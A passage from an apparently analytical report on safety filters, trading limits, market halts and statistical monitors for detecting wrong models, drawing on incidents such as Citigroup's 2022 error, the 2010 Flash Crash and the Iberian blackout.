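The strongest argument for learned barriers is that good written ones are hard to find. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that barrier functions are generally difficult to derive by hand. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the usual methods for calculating safe sets scale poorly to complex systems and can produce sets much smaller than necessary. A robot restricted to a small part of its safe range may be useless. The friction experiment also shows that a learned barrier does not necessarily fail as soon as conditions change.

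However, inspecting a learned barrier does not show how far conditions can change before it fails, and the same is true of the program that learned price impact only from small orders. Proofs do not remove this problem. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves an upper limit on the expected harm from a learned shield, but the limit depends on how accurately a learned function estimates that harm. If the controller and its monitor learned from the same data, they may also share a blind spot and fail together (a common-mode failure).

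Engineers can combine the two approaches. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which a neural network proposes a recovery path and a simpler monitor checks whether that path is safe. If it isn't, the system follows the last path that passed. The network can therefore be arbitrarily complex, because a bad proposal reduces performance but not safety. The check still depends on a reasonable model of how the machine moves. This seems a better use of learning than relying on a network both to choose actions and to judge their safety.

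### Lost performance

An envelope usually slows a system down even when its model is right. If b were 2, the voltage controller alone would remove a deviation of 6 in one step. With the cap, the deviation goes to 4.4, then 2.16, then 0. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards fell when the shield was first updated and recovered as the program adapted, but they stayed lower if risky behaviour was profitable. Trading firms can profit from risky behaviour, so they have a reason to set their own limits loosely.

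A shield doesn't always reduce performance, as the friction experiment showed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds a benefit for programs that learn from a fixed set of past data. With a shield, the average result in the worst 1 percent of cases was better than the overall average without one. Unsafe states carried a penalty in the test tasks, so avoiding them also raised the score. Shields are less likely to bring such a benefit where the person who profits from a risk doesn't bear the loss.

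False alarms and complexity are further drawbacks of a safety envelope. Nesti and colleagues had to divide processors, sensors and ports between the neural network and the safety programs, and needed several attempts to make the two sides communicate reliably. A fault in the envelope can also cause an accident. If a navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added separate checks on the data it uses. Hobbs and colleagues ask who checks the checker. The usual answer is to keep the envelope simple enough for people to verify, which is another argument for written limits.

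### Hazards nobody listed

A filter protects only against the violations its designers specified. The voltage cap would not prevent a dangerous change in frequency, just as load shedding in Spain did not protect against excessive voltage.

The exceptions for Auto GCAS show how much designers have to foresee. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when the angle of attack is too high. A sudden pull-up in any of these situations could cause the crash that the system is meant to prevent. Each rule is easy to understand, but designers could not have derived the refuelling rule from a formula for avoiding the ground.

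Engineers can limit this problem by stating the conditions in which they expect the system to be safe. *Human-AI Safety* calls these conditions the operational design domain. For Ariane 5's inertial units, they would have included the range of horizontal velocities the units could handle, and engineers could have compared that range with the velocities on the new rocket's path. This method doesn't protect against conditions that nobody thought to include.

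### Systems with no safe fallback

Most of these designs need a safe action for the filter to fall back on. A rover can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues describe filters for vehicles that can't, which send an aeroplane into a circle in clear airspace or put a spacecraft into an orbit that avoids its neighbour. These fallbacks can't continue indefinitely, because the aeroplane, for example, needs fuel to keep circling.

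The fallback also has to be available soon enough. *Physical AI* says safe switching requires a region from which recovery is possible and enough time for the sensors and the switch to work. The fallback must also be safe for the wider system. In the Spanish blackout, disconnecting protected each plant but not the grid.

Trading systems have a similar difficulty. A filter can stop a program's orders in less than a second, but the firm still owns whatever the program has bought, and the value of those holdings keeps changing. If the firm borrowed to buy them, its lender may force it to sell while the filter is blocking sell orders.

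## Do trading limits and halts stop cascades in practice?

Stock markets have safety limits at several levels. The firm that sends an order checks it first, and the exchange then runs its own checks. If a share's price moves too far from its recent average, the exchanges pause trading in that share. If the whole market falls far enough, they stop trading in every share.

### Checks at the firm and the exchange

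The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. The rule requires a broker that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls that limit its financial exposure, including exposure from orders that customers send through its connection. The broker's chief executive signs a certificate each year based on periodic tests of these controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

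The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, is more specific. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires trading firms to block orders that are unusually large by value or number of shares, use price collars to block orders outside a set price range, and cap the number of messages they send. Article 12 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange.

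Exchanges run similar checks but apply their price collars to one order at a time, according to *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A firm's own collars must also apply over a period of time. Checks on single orders would have done little against the selling program of May 2010, because the damage came from the combined size and speed of its many sales.

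A limit can also cause an error. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes such an error at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup entered an equal purchase and sale, which should have offset each other. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and placed 2 million shares' worth without a price limit. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

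### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Four years later, the same firm made a much larger mistake. On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created sell orders worth $444 billion.

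A field on the screen should have shown the basket's value and revealed the error, but its price feed was down. The system used a default price of −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. A pop-up then showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click.

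| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm rejects orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders after trading begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain active until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the fall "coincided" with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

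False data caused the incident, not a wrong model, but it is still a good test of the limits. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on the value of the order in each share. Orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The New York desk had a hard block on the value of a whole basket, set at $4 billion in 2022. That block would have cancelled the whole basket, but Citigroup had never extended it to London.

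Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change afterwards. On the day of the error, it suspended only eight orders. In a crisis, firms tend to loosen limits that interrupt normal business, and someone has to remember to tighten them again.

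Monitoring was no more effective than the pop-up. One team did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders, and another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 but did not manage to cancel the orders until 9:10:30, after several attempts. At that morning's average pace, Citigroup sold another $350 million in those three and a half minutes. The selling algorithm probably limited the damage as much as any control did, because it spread the orders over the day, which gave the trader time to notice.

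Citigroup has since added the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for a single share to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5 percent. A mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold that morning, could still pass the first two limits. It would put much less pressure on prices if it were sold evenly over a full day.

### Price bands for single shares

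After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades in a share outside a band around its recent price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current widths:

| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 companies, and more heavily traded funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
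| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

The bands around the larger companies' shares double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The centre of each band is a reference price, usually the average price of trades in the last five minutes. If that is $25 for an S&P 500 company, the band is

$25.00 ± 5% = $23.75 to $26.25

If sellers lower the best available offer to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take those offers or the sellers cancel them in time. Otherwise, trading in the share stops on all exchanges for five minutes.

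The share's main exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and executes them at a single price. Suppose someone wants to sell 3,000 shares, and the only buy orders are for 1,000 shares at $23.80 and 2,000 at $20. Without a band, the sale would immediately push the price down to $20. If buyers enter orders for another 2,000 shares at $23.50 during the five-minute pause, the auction can sell all 3,000 at $23.50. If no new buy orders arrive, the auction price is $20 and the pause has only delayed the fall.

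Because the reference price follows the market, the bands do little to stop a steady decline. The exchanges' systems update the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. A share that drops 1 percent a minute is therefore at most about 3.5 percent below its reference price, and it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a pause. This is why the pause never started in Wang and Saxena's main simulations.

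There were 10,763 pauses in 2025, up 22.5 percent from 2024, and about 65 percent were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. Only 11 percent of the countdowns ended in a pause. The committee concluded that the bands need no adjustment, and no substantive amendments took effect that year. But the committee counted how often the mechanism acted and did not estimate what prices would have done without it. The exchanges behind the LULD Plan believe it has reduced the harm from sudden price movements, though they are judging their own system.

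The main recent change is to overnight trading. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, introduces price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which exchanges expect to start using on 6 December. The lower limit is usually 20 percent below the day's closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and trades at $46 at 7:45 p.m., its overnight band is $36.80 to $60.

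These bands stay fixed all night, so even a slow fall can reach one. Reaching a band does not trigger an automatic pause, but the main exchange can choose to halt the share, which then stays closed until the night session ends. Waiting for the morning makes sense because a five-minute auction might not find a better price with few buyers awake.

### 24 August 2015

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply when the market opened and exchanges paused trading more than 1,000 times. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares.

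A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares it holds and sell those shares. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth. Suppose 30 percent of a fund's holdings are halted, and a dealer can't tell whether those shares will reopen 5 or 15 percent lower. The value of the whole fund is then uncertain by 3 percent, and a careful dealer will buy it only at a discount. If the dealer also can't sell the holdings, or fears a pause in the fund itself, the discount has to be larger.

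The bands could also slow a recovery. At the time, they were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so the band for a large fund was 10 percent. If a fund's holdings were worth $100 but its reference price had dropped to $80, it could not trade above $88. Buyers who knew its value could push the price up to that limit, but doing so could trigger another pause.

Each pause was reasonable for the share or fund considered alone. But dealers relied on prices in one security to trade another, so the designers were wrong to model securities separately, just as it is wrong to test voltage controllers one at a time.

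Exchanges later changed several rules. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) ended the double-width bands in the first 15 minutes. Narrower bands stop an absurd price sooner, but they can also interrupt more trading. In 2025, 17 percent of pauses occurred in those 15 minutes, which make up 4 percent of the trading day. If a share opens without any trades, the plan now uses the previous day's closing price as the first reference price, so a distorted opening quote can't affect it.

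### Halting the whole market

US market-wide circuit breakers are based on the S&P 500's total fall since the previous day's close, whether the fall is fast or slow. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day.

The 7 percent breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent on those days. On the first three, it closed below the level at which trading had halted, so the halts did not end the falls, but the index never reached the 13 percent threshold.

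These results fit several explanations. The halts may have calmed traders, or the news may not have justified a larger fall. According to MIT's business school, Hui Chen, a finance professor at the university, asked whether the market needed to stop so often during a major fundamental shock. Unlike in May 2010, there was an obvious reason for prices to fall, and a halt cannot correct a fall that reflects real losses. Other countries add only a few cases. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine circuit-breaker events in six countries in the same month as these halts.

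China had a worse experience with its new breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016. The breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The index passed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it passed them again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the breaker from 8 January.

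*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. But Chinese shares fell further later that month without the breaker, so it was not the only cause of the falls.

The small gap between the two Chinese thresholds was an obvious weakness. Suppose that after the first halt an index moves at random, with a standard deviation of 3 percent over the rest of the day. It would touch a limit 2 points lower about half the time, but a limit 6 points lower, as in the United States, only about 5 percent of the time. After the first halt in China, traders therefore had reason to think they might soon be unable to sell at all, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

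### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they could not sell during it. Their sales bring the halt closer, which gives others a reason to sell. The safeguard itself creates this feedback loop, which is called the magnet effect.

Borrowing strengthens the incentive to sell before a halt. Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debts of 80. While the market is open, it can sell as prices fall. During a halt it can't, and if prices reopen more than 20 percent lower, it is bankrupt. To survive a 25 percent drop with equity of 20, it can hold at most 80 in assets, so it has to sell 20 before the halt starts. Without the circuit breaker, it might not have sold anything yet.

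*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With a breaker, prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, trading increases, and large falls become more likely than large rises. An earlier version with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also finds that a breaker tends to lower share prices and makes them more likely to reach the trigger price.

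A rough calculation shows that higher volatility makes an index much more likely to reach a halt threshold. If the index is 2 percentage points above the threshold and moves at random with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point over the next hour, it has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold in that time. If fear of the halt doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 32 percent.

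In the 2024 model, circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why people trade. A halt harms investors who need to trade to share risks, but it can protect people from their own irrational speculation.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model's predictions. Price ceilings, which limit how far a single share may rise in a day, also provide evidence. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines shares that hit their ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. The exact figure is not reliable, because only a small group of shares hit their ceilings.

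The main problem with this evidence is that markets often become more volatile as they fall, whether or not they have a breaker. Researchers who study only days with a halt will also find that prices accelerated towards the threshold, because they leave out the days when prices turned back. The US record gives the theory limited support at best. None of the four halts in March 2020 led to a second at 13 percent, though one might expect at least one to have done so if thresholds always pulled prices strongly towards them. But the second threshold was 6 percentage points beyond the first, so this is little evidence of what happens very close to a limit.

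The magnet effect is therefore probably real in some markets, but its size is uncertain. It seems most dangerous where thresholds are close together and a halt could last all day, as in China. A five-minute pause in one share gives traders much less reason to rush to trade before it starts.

One proposed remedy for the magnet effect is to trigger halts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds mathematically that this reduces the effect. Traders would have no fixed price to race towards and would find it harder to predict when they might lose access to the market. A rapid recovery could also trigger a halt as easily as a fall.

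### When many firms have the same threshold

Firms also set their own limits, and in May 2010 many buyers stopped trading at once because their limits were similar. Suppose ten firms are buying, and the price falls 1 percent for every 100 shares that each firm buys. A sale of 3,000 shares, divided equally between them, lowers the price by 3 percent. If every firm stops trading after a 3 percent fall, the next seller finds no buyers. If five firms stop at 3 percent and five at 6 percent, the remaining five can still buy another 1,000 shares, which lowers the price by a further 2 percent.

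Staggered limits help for the same reason that widely spaced relay settings would have helped in Spain. But the five firms with looser limits take larger losses, so each firm would prefer that the others stay. Firms can also end up with the same limit unintentionally, for example by copying a common software setting or choosing a round number.

A coordinated halt deals with this problem by stopping both buyers and sellers on every exchange at once. When private limits remove only the buyers, the remaining sellers push the price down because almost no one is left to buy. When one exchange stops and others stay open, sellers can move to a market with fewer buyers, as they did in May 2010. The reopening auction is meant to bring buyers and sellers back at the same moment, so that no firm has to return first.

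A five-minute trading halt only works if firms return in time for the auction that reopens the market. A firm whose software shuts down after a large fall may need more than five minutes to check its data and positions, and if many firms need ten, the auction will start without them.

European rules may soon require exchanges to choose their thresholds more systematically. In April 2025, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, sent the European Commission a draft that would require trading venues to have circuit breakers, either halts or price collars, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*. The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) reports that exchanges would have to consider each instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, but could still set thresholds for a whole class of assets. Thresholds fitted to individual shares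 would be less likely to halt many shares at once, which might have helped the dealers in August 2015.

### Limits on one firm and halts for everyone

The evidence is stronger for limits on a single firm, because one can often calculate their effect. In the Citigroup incident, the $444 billion basket would have exceeded a $4 billion limit whatever other traders did, and the FCA states that such a limit would have prevented the incident. A working position limit would have stopped Knight Capital's orders within a minute. But these limits depend on firms to install them, set them at sensible levels and keep people from overriding them. Inspectors can check all three before an accident.

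Nobody can calculate the effect of a market-wide halt in the same way, because it depends on whether buyers return and how traders behave when they expect a halt. These halts are also rare, so researchers have few cases to compare, and they usually occur when important news is moving prices. Pauses in single shares are common enough for better studies, but a pause that helps one share can still disrupt a fund that holds it.

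Limits on individual firms do not address the larger problem of cascades in which every firm stays within its limits. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each of the 400 language-model agents held about $30,000 in shares, too little to trigger a broker's order-size check. A market-wide halt can interrupt this kind of selling, although its benefits are harder to prove.

Exchanges could learn more by varying the rules deliberately, for instance by giving similar shares pauses of different lengths. They could also learn something, though less, from the new overnight bands, because they have promised to collect data on them before proposing permanent rules. A comparison with daytime trading will be hard to interpret because the night session has different rules and a different number of buyers.

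## Can monitoring detect a wrong model in time?

Order limits and trading halts react to the size of an order or a price move. A monitor that checks a model's predictions can react earlier, because a wrong model usually makes wrong predictions before it does serious harm.

Residual monitoring compares each new measurement with the model's prediction. If the model is right, the differences, called residuals, look like noise. They average zero, keep roughly the same spread, and can't be predicted from earlier ones. In the first example, the share-selling program predicted that the price would fall 10 cents, but it fell 30. If ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 20 cents, one such residual means little, but ten in a row would be strong evidence that the model is wrong.

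### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test adds up small errors that point the same way. Let z be the residual in standard deviations. After each observation, the monitor calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes 5. A second sum does the same for negative residuals. The allowance of 0.5 drains the sum when the residuals are only noise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the shift the monitor should detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

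| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at the ninth observation, although no residual exceeds 2.1. A rule that required a single residual beyond 3 would take about 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

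SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that this test gives a false alarm every 465 observations on average and detects a one-standard-deviation shift in about 10 observations. With a reading every second, the test would detect the shift in about 10 seconds but give a false alarm every 7 minutes and 45 seconds on average. With one reading per trading day, false alarms would average almost two years apart, but detection would take about two weeks.

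Lowering the threshold speeds up detection a little and multiplies the false alarms:

| Threshold | Observations to detect the shift | False alarms per 6.5-hour trading day, one reading a second | Time between false alarms, one reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 | about 50 | 22 months |
| 4 | 8.4 | about 140 | 8 months |
| 3 | 6.4 | about 400 | 12 weeks |

Raising the threshold is a better option because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. By a standard approximation, with readings every second, a threshold of about 14.4 would give one false alarm per trading year and detect the shift in about 29 seconds.

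Engineers can also start the sum at half the threshold, which helps if the fault may already be present when the monitor starts. According to SigmaXL, this cuts detection time from 10.4 observations to 6.35 and shortens the time between false alarms only slightly, from 465 observations to 430.

### Why market data break the test

These figures assume that the residuals are independent and normally distributed, with constant variance. Market data violate all three assumptions. Volatile minutes tend to follow volatile minutes, and extreme price changes are more common than a normal distribution allows.

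If volatility doubles while the model's predictions remain correct on average, the test with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 14 observations instead of every 465. The stricter test gives one about every four minutes instead of once a year. Positive correlation between residuals also makes false alarms more frequent. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive residuals and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum of residuals is three times what the test assumes.

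The obvious remedy, dividing each residual by a recent estimate of volatility, can hide a failure that itself raises volatility. Suppose a wrong model produces an average error of 20 cents, and the resulting turmoil raises the standard deviation from 20 cents to 40. The average scaled residual drops from 1 to 0.5, which the allowance cancels, so the sum no longer tends to rise.

### VPIN and the 2010 Flash Crash

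The best-known attempt at an early warning for markets is VPIN, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed it in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010) as a measure of "toxic" order flow, meaning orders that cause losses for the traders who supply liquidity. Those traders may leave if they expect losses, and prices can then fall a long way.

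VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume, so it updates faster when trading is heavy. In each bucket, it compares the volume that buyers initiated, V_B, with the volume that sellers initiated, V_S:

VPIN = average of |V_S − V_B| / V over the last 50 buckets

where V is the size of a bucket, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A bucket of 40,000 contracts with 26,000 purchases and 14,000 sales has an imbalance of 30 percent.

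Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN for E-mini futures had reached the highest level in the contract's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, two minutes before the big sale began. López de Prado told a reporter that VPIN could have anticipated trouble two hours ahead and would be "much more effective than a circuit breaker" (quoted in Andersen and Bondarenko, *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*). In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), Easley and colleagues suggested that regulators could use VPIN to slow or halt trading before a crash. They disclosed that they had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest.

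Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from trading records that began in January 2008. They found that it was elevated just before the crash but reached a record only afterwards. It had been higher on 26 earlier days, or 4.3 percent of the days before the crash. An alarm set low enough to go off just before the crash would also have gone off on those 26 days, so only about one in 27 alarms would have been correct. A later version of VPIN had exceeded its level just before the crash on 49 earlier days.

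Their deeper objection is that VPIN largely measures how busy and volatile the market is. The original version labels all the volume in a minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. If prices move up or down at random and 4,000 contracts trade per minute, a bucket of 40,000 takes ten minutes to fill, the labels partly cancel, and the average imbalance is about 25 percent. If 20,000 trade per minute, the bucket fills in two minutes and the average rises to 50 percent, even though buyers and sellers are no more unequal than before.

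The later version of VPIN splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change. If the price doesn't change, it counts half the volume as buying. If the price rises by one standard deviation, it counts 84 percent as buying, an imbalance of 68 percent. A fall of the same size gives the same imbalance toward selling. The inferred imbalance therefore grows with the size of the price change, and since volatile periods tend to persist, almost anything built from recent price changes will predict volatility. When Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN added no predictive power.

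Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. They also argued that isolated high readings in the past were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) replied in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, which circulated before the journal printed the exchange, that they had tested both versions. In their data, an hour before the crash, the original version was at its 95th percentile and the later one at its 79th. The original version had stayed above its 95th-percentile level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. They add that percentiles are misleading here because VPIN produces about 50 values a day, so the later version reached its 99th percentile on 3.1 percent of days, or about eight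 days a year.

The independent research came mainly from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was an affiliate. Its researchers searched more than 16,000 designs and reported a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent. But they counted an alarm as correct if above-average volatility followed, which is far more common than a crash. Andersen and Bondarenko applied a similar test to S&P 500 futures using plain volatility, and had no false alarms once volatility passed its 95th percentile. The laboratory's tests covered many other contracts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

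The two sides also disagree about how to tell purchases from sales. When Easley and colleagues classified trades one by one, VPIN fell to unusually low levels after the crash. They blamed misclassification because prices were rising by more than 4 percent and balanced trading seemed implausible. In *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko then compared classifications with records that identified the true buyer and seller. The trade-by-trade rule misclassified 2.3 percent of trades and the version based on price changes misclassified 8.3 percent, with more errors when markets were volatile.

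Andersen and Bondarenko have the better case, mainly because they compared VPIN with simpler measures. At 2 p.m. on 6 May, the VIX divided by its average over the past month was near its 99th percentile, while the later version of VPIN was at about its 80th. This shows that VPIN was neither the only sign of stress nor the clearest, but they too chose their comparison after the crash, so it does not prove that the VIX would give useful warnings in future.

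### Oscillations on power grids

Engineers know what an unstable oscillation looks like, so grid operators have an easier task. Instruments called phasor measurement units record voltage and current many times a second, with clocks synchronised by satellite, so that engineers can compare distant places at the same instant. For its review of the Iberian blackout, EPRI used such data from 74 points in Spain. It applied Prony analysis, which fits the measurements with waves that grow or shrink at a constant rate:

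x(t) = A·e^(−σt)·cos(2πft + φ)

Here A is the initial size of the swing, f its frequency, φ its starting phase and σ its rate of decay. The damping ratio is roughly σ/(2πf). For a swing that repeats every five seconds, like the second Iberian oscillation, a damping ratio of 5 percent halves the swing in 11 seconds. At 1 percent, halving takes 55 seconds, and at zero the swing never fades.

Measuring low damping takes time. In ten seconds, a swing with 1 percent damping shrinks by only about 12 percent, a change that noise can hide. The delay did little harm in Spain, because the oscillations began half an hour before the collapse and operators acted on them. Interpreting the oscillations was harder. EPRI found a component at twice the main frequency, which can indicate that a single device is driving the swing, in which case operators have to find that device.

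The damping ratio also did not show that the remedies would raise the voltage. EPRI did see a sign of that danger in the recordings, where the voltage reacted too strongly to changes in generation, exports and the operators' actions. A residual monitor could check for this directly. If the model predicts a rise of 1 kilovolt for each 100-megawatt cut in output and operators repeatedly see 3 kilovolts, the model understates the response by a factor of three. An error of that kind made a stable controller unstable in the voltage loop.

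### Alarms for learned models

A learned model can go wrong when its inputs differ from its training data, so some monitors check the inputs before anyone knows the outcome. A range check would have flagged the order for 100,000 shares sent to the program that had learned price impact from orders of up to 10,000.

Unusual combinations of values are harder to detect than single extreme values. Suppose trading volume and the number of waiting buy orders usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8, but volume is now two standard deviations above average and waiting orders are two below. Neither value is extreme alone, but a distance measure that accounts for the correlation puts the combination 6.3 units from the average, compared with 2.1 if both had been two above. The selling program of May 2010 ran in a market with roughly this mix of heavy volume and few buyers.

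An alarm that flags unfamiliar inputs cannot detect a change in how the world responds to familiar ones. If each unit of action starts to move the voltage by 5 kilovolts instead of 2, the first readings may look normal. Text is even harder to monitor, because a false headline can closely resemble thousands of true ones. Few input monitors would flag the small wording change that made Gemini much more likely to sell in response to an old hoax.

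Another approach is to run several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. This works only if they make different mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, so their agreement would be little more reassuring than one model's answer.

Conformal prediction attaches a calibrated interval to each forecast. Suppose a program has forecast 99 past prices that were not used to train it. To get a 90 percent interval, it sorts the sizes of its errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that is 12 cents, the interval is the new forecast plus or minus 12 cents. The interval will contain the next price at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model, provided that the old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order.

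Feedback breaks that condition, because the program's own trades change the prices it is forecasting. The guarantee also holds only on average. If crises take up 1 percent of the time, an interval that covers 91 percent of calm outcomes and no crisis outcomes still meets the 90 percent target.

Adaptive versions widen the interval after each miss. One common rule adjusts the permitted error rate a:

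a(next) = a + 0.01·(0.10 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers a by 0.009. Starting from 0.10, a falls below zero after 12 misses in a row, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. With one forecast a minute that takes 12 minutes, longer than the steepest part of the 2010 crash. An infinite interval is an honest alarm, but it gives a trader no forecast to use.

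Good calibration can also hide a harmful model. If a forecast helps cause the fall it predicts, as in the earlier retraining example, its interval can be narrow and still contain the outcome. To detect the problem, the program would have to vary its own trades and measure the effect, as adaptive controllers do with small test signals.

### Failure times and response times

A person can prevent harm only if they can detect a failure, decide what to do and act before it finishes. A Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault. In 2022, a Citigroup trader took three and a half minutes to cancel orders after noticing an unexpected position.

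| Incident | Sign of trouble | Time until serious harm | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Both inertial units shut down | A few seconds | Automatic, if a safe action exists |
| X-15, 1967 | Tail surfaces swing at full speed | 17 seconds | Automatic |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage starts its final rise | About 90 seconds | Automatic |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | E-mini prices start to fall steeply | About 4½ minutes | Automatic pause, then human review |
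| VIX futures, 2018 | Traders bid up prices before the issuers buy | About 40 minutes | Human, but issuers had promised to trade |
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Losses far beyond the models' range | Three days | Human, but selling deepened the losses |

In the Flash Crash, a monitor with readings every second might have taken 10 seconds to detect a modest shift. If someone had then taken three and a half minutes to respond, as the Citigroup trader did, only about 50 of the roughly 270 seconds available would have been left to work out whether the alarm was real. With readings every minute, detection alone could have taken 10 minutes. Larger errors are detected sooner, and a shift of three standard deviations takes fewer than three readings on average.

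Alarms for failures that last less than a few minutes therefore need to act automatically, and they need high thresholds. If each of the 50 daily false alarms in the earlier example stopped trading for five minutes, trading would stop for over four hours of a six-and-a-half-hour day. A firm could use a low threshold to notify a person and a higher one to block new orders. Notifying a person helps only if somebody is checking for alerts, and Knight's staff generally did not read the emails that warned of its faulty server.

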